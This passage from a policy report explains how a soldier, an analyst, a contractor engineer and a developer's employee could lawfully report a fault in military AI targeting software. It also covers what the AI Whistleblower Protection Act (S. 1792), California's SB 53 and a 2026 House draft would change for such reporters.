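She should leave images, scores, locations and mission records on the classified system that holds them. She can call the inspector general's office without giving details and ask how to deliver a classified complaint. In her own unclassified notes, she can usually record when she reported a safety concern and to whom. If her commander later takes action against her, those notes would help her prove that he already knew about the report.

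She can also write an unclassified letter to any senator. In it, she could say that she has reported a serious safety problem with equipment her unit uses and ask the senator to make sure someone investigates. She should not name the software or describe the fault unless she is certain that those facts are unclassified. Even with so little detail, the senator's staff can ask the inspector general what happened to the complaint.

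Her greatest remaining risk is a transfer that her commander can justify on other grounds. Investigating the software may also take months, and she may have to keep using it during that time.

### The analyst

The analyst can report the errors to a supervisor or an inspector general under the intelligence reprisal law. The safest way to get the complaint to Congress is through the ICIG. The complaint should explain how the errors affect intelligence, for example that other analysts copy the software's identifications into their reports. This makes it harder for officials to dismiss the complaint as a weapons problem.

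The analyst's evidence may be harder to handle than the sergeant's. The analyst found the errors by comparing the software's output with other intelligence, and some of that intelligence may come from a program that the inspector general's staff cannot access, which could delay the inquiry. The analyst can reduce the delay by describing the fault in a complaint at the lowest classification that allows a clear account and listing the more sensitive evidence in a separate annex. The inspector general can then start work while waiting for access to the evidence in the annex.

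The analyst should also confirm in writing that they intend to report to Congress, to start the 14-day period. The main remaining risk is losing a security clearance on a pretext that a court will probably not examine.

### The engineer

The engineer has to find out which agency is the customer before deciding where to report. On an ordinary Army contract, the engineer can write to the DoD inspector general, the contracting officer and the company's compliance office. On an intelligence contract, the engineer should use the narrower list of recipients that applies to the analyst.

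In the report, the engineer should identify the test, the requirement, the result and the date of the waiver, and ask whether the official who signed the waiver saw the complete result. If the company left the misleading scores out of its own report, the engineer may have evidence of fraud as well as danger, and should speak to a lawyer about the False Claims Act before the company learns of the complaint.

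The test report must stay on the company's approved classified system. An engineer who fears someone will delete it can ask the inspector general to preserve it and can give its title and number in the secure complaint so investigators can find it.

Even on an ordinary contract, the engineer could lose a security clearance. The engineer could also lose the job because of a binding government order, and might then have nobody to sue.

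### The developer's employee

The fourth person, who works for the model's developer, has the fewest secrets to protect and the least certain legal position. If the developer is a defense contractor or subcontractor, the employee has the same rights as the engineer on an ordinary defense contract. But a developer that sells its model under an ordinary commercial license, rather than a contract written for the military, may argue that it is neither a contractor nor a subcontractor. The employee should ask a lawyer how the program acquired the model before relying on the defense contractor law.

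The error report is unclassified, but the employee should not ask the engineer to confirm how the military uses the model. The employee can report only the model's behavior and let a cleared investigator connect it to the targeting software.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is reasonable, since a sudden shutdown could endanger people in the middle of an operation. But an internal report of unsafe behavior may not be enough to get it fixed, because the company may have to persuade the government to accept a correction.

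Employees of AI companies have also worried about agreements they sign when they leave. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

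The signers complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. This gap is smaller in defense work, where the contractor statute protects reports of danger, but it remains serious for employees whose companies the statute does not cover.

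It can also be hard to prove why a company fired someone. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case of an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the accusation. The timing is suspicious but does not settle the dispute, and the outcome of such cases may depend on who has the burden of proof.

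### What S. 1792 would add

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would forbid employers to fire, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish workers for lawfully reporting certain AI problems. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. The employer could be any person or company in commerce that pays them for work, so an AI developer's employee would not have to show that the developer was a defense contractor.

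The sergeant and the analyst would probably gain nothing from the bill, because it does not name federal agencies as employers and courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government.

A worker could report two kinds of problem. The first, an "AI security vulnerability", is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. A worker could use this category to report that the developer left an advanced model's files on an unprotected server, but not to report misleading confidence scores.

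The second kind is an "AI violation", which includes any violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. It also includes a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Because national security is covered, the employee reporting the targeting software could rely on the danger to troops and missions without arguing about who counts as the public.

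Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to remove the words about an appropriate response. They write for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports the bill. They argue that an employee would have to show both the danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. In the targeting example, the developer might say it had sent the customer a technical note and the customer had accepted the risk.

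The objection is sound, but the bill reduces the problem in two ways. It protects workers who "reasonably believe" that the conduct is a violation, so they do not have to prove that the response was inadequate. It also refers to "any failure" without specifying whose, so a worker could argue that the program official failed to respond properly even if the developer did its part. Removing the condition would still be better, because a worker deciding whether to speak needs a rule that is easy to understand.

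The permitted recipients are:

- an appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor, or another person at the company whom the worker reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem

For reports inside the company, this list is broader than the defense contractor law's, because it covers any supervisor. For reports outside the company, it may be narrower, because it does not mention inspectors general and probably does not cover contracting officers. The DoD inspector general might still qualify as a law enforcement agency, since that office has criminal investigators. Even if S. 1792 passes, the engineer should therefore still choose a recipient under the defense contractor law.

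### Remedies and a possible trap

A worker who suffers reprisal would complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary does not issue a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and demand a jury. A worker who wins would receive reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs. The civilian burden of proof, which is favorable to the worker, would apply.

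Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Secretary of Labor before going to court. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. The limits for the court case are longer, at six years from the reprisal and three years from learning the important facts. A worker who reads only those limits could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the case.

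Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. The bill would have helped someone in Kokotajlo's position if he had signed the agreement and then made a protected report to Congress. It would not have let him criticize OpenAI freely in the press, because it does not list the press as a recipient.

Gitau and colleagues would go further and forbid companies from discouraging protected reports in any way, modeled on a Securities and Exchange Commission rule. An unenforceable agreement can still silence someone who does not know it is unenforceable. They would also cover researchers at outside organizations that test AI models. These researchers may discover that a developer hid a bad result, but the current text may not cover them because they work for neither the developer nor one of its paid contractors.

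### Would it reach classified work?

S. 1792 would cover some people who do classified work, but it would not give them a new way to disclose classified information. It would protect only a "lawful act" and contains no procedure for delivering classified information securely. If the engineer described the secret test result to a senator's uncleared assistant, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. The engineer would still have to take the secret details to a cleared inspector general.

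The bill could fill a large gap for unclassified reports because, unlike the defense contractor statute, it does not exclude intelligence contracts. An engineer on such a contract could report the danger without classified details and, if the company retaliated, take the case to a jury. The state secrets privilege and the loss of a clearance would remain obstacles, as they are under existing contractor laws.

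Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill with five cosponsors from both parties on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The House companion bill is H.R. 3460. In a statement, Grassley's office listed 22 supporting groups, which argued that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

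Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on November 5. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and three of the bill's Senate cosponsors are Democrats, so someone may well introduce it again. But Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is not yet clear what the new majority will do about AI.

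### California's law and the June 2026 draft

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers at the developers of the most powerful AI models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

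SB 53 probably doesn't cover the targeting fault. Its danger category requires a catastrophic risk, such as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, and the image model in the targeting software might be much smaller. California's general whistleblower law might protect the developer's employee better if the company had broken some other rule.

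Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, copies much of S. 1792. It covers the same kinds of workers, protects reports to nearly the same recipients, and has the same remedies and ban on waivers. But it defines an AI violation as only a violation of federal law or related rules, which leaves out S. 1792's category for a failure to respond to danger.

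Section 113 may also protect reports of danger through a cross-reference. It covers "any other lawful disclosure" under the main provisions of the 1989 civilian whistleblower act, which include reports of a substantial and specific danger. If a court applied those categories to private employees, the developer's employee could report the danger without showing that anyone had responded badly to it. But Congress wrote those provisions for federal employees and applicants, so a company could argue that the cross-reference adds no protection for its workers. Congress could remove the doubt by listing danger directly in Section 113.

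The draft also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion limits the duties the draft places on developers, so there are fewer legal violations that an employee could report. It does not directly limit section 113, which has its own definitions.

Another part of the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The block would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, while section 113 has no end date. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two sponsors, expects it to replace state safety laws for advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois. SB 53's employment protections might survive if a court decided that they regulate retaliation rather than model development.

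The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills. Eleven had cleared the House Science Committee by September, but none had reached the House floor. The main safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on July 23 and was waiting for a hearing in another committee. Saxena reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the other sponsor, hoped to combine the bills for a floor vote in December. It is unclear whether that package would include the whistleblower section.

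### Whether anyone can check the claim

An inspector general may understand that a test was waived without understanding why the software failed it. To decide whether the confidence scores are misleading, someone would have to obtain the images, establish what the objects were and compare the results. The best experts may work for the program office or the contractor, both of which have a reason to defend the software.

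The DoD inspector general examines military AI. On February 11, 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) listed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven, a program that uses AI to find objects in images and video. Maven is probably the closest real counterpart to the targeting software in the example. The report is classified and has no redacted public version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators tested Maven's accuracy, examined its management or did both.

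That evaluation shows that the office can get access to a secret AI program, an advantage over most outside experts. But the office may still be unable to assess a new complaint within seven days, because an evaluation usually has its own staff and schedule, while the person who first reads a complaint may know nothing about AI.

Better testing standards would help. NSPM-11 orders the Defense Department and the DNI to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days (by early October 2026), for review before any publication. If those methods include a way to check confidence scores, an inspector general could ask whether the program followed it. On an ordinary contract, the engineer can also go to the Government Accountability Office, a permitted recipient with its own scientists and engineers.

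There is no well-known public case in which someone used these statutes to report a faulty military AI system. People may have complained without the public learning of it, because inspectors general protect complainants' names, much of the evidence would be classified, and a published summary of a reprisal case may describe the punishment but not what the person reported.

The best-known objections came in 2018, when more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven because they did not want it to build technology for war. The protest led Google not to renew the contract, but it was mainly a disagreement about policy, which the whistleblower statutes do not protect. Daniel Hale's documents described mistaken killings in drone strikes, but he gave them to a reporter, and they were not about a fault in an AI system. Neither case shows what an inspector general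 would do with a secret report that a model's scores no longer match its accuracy.
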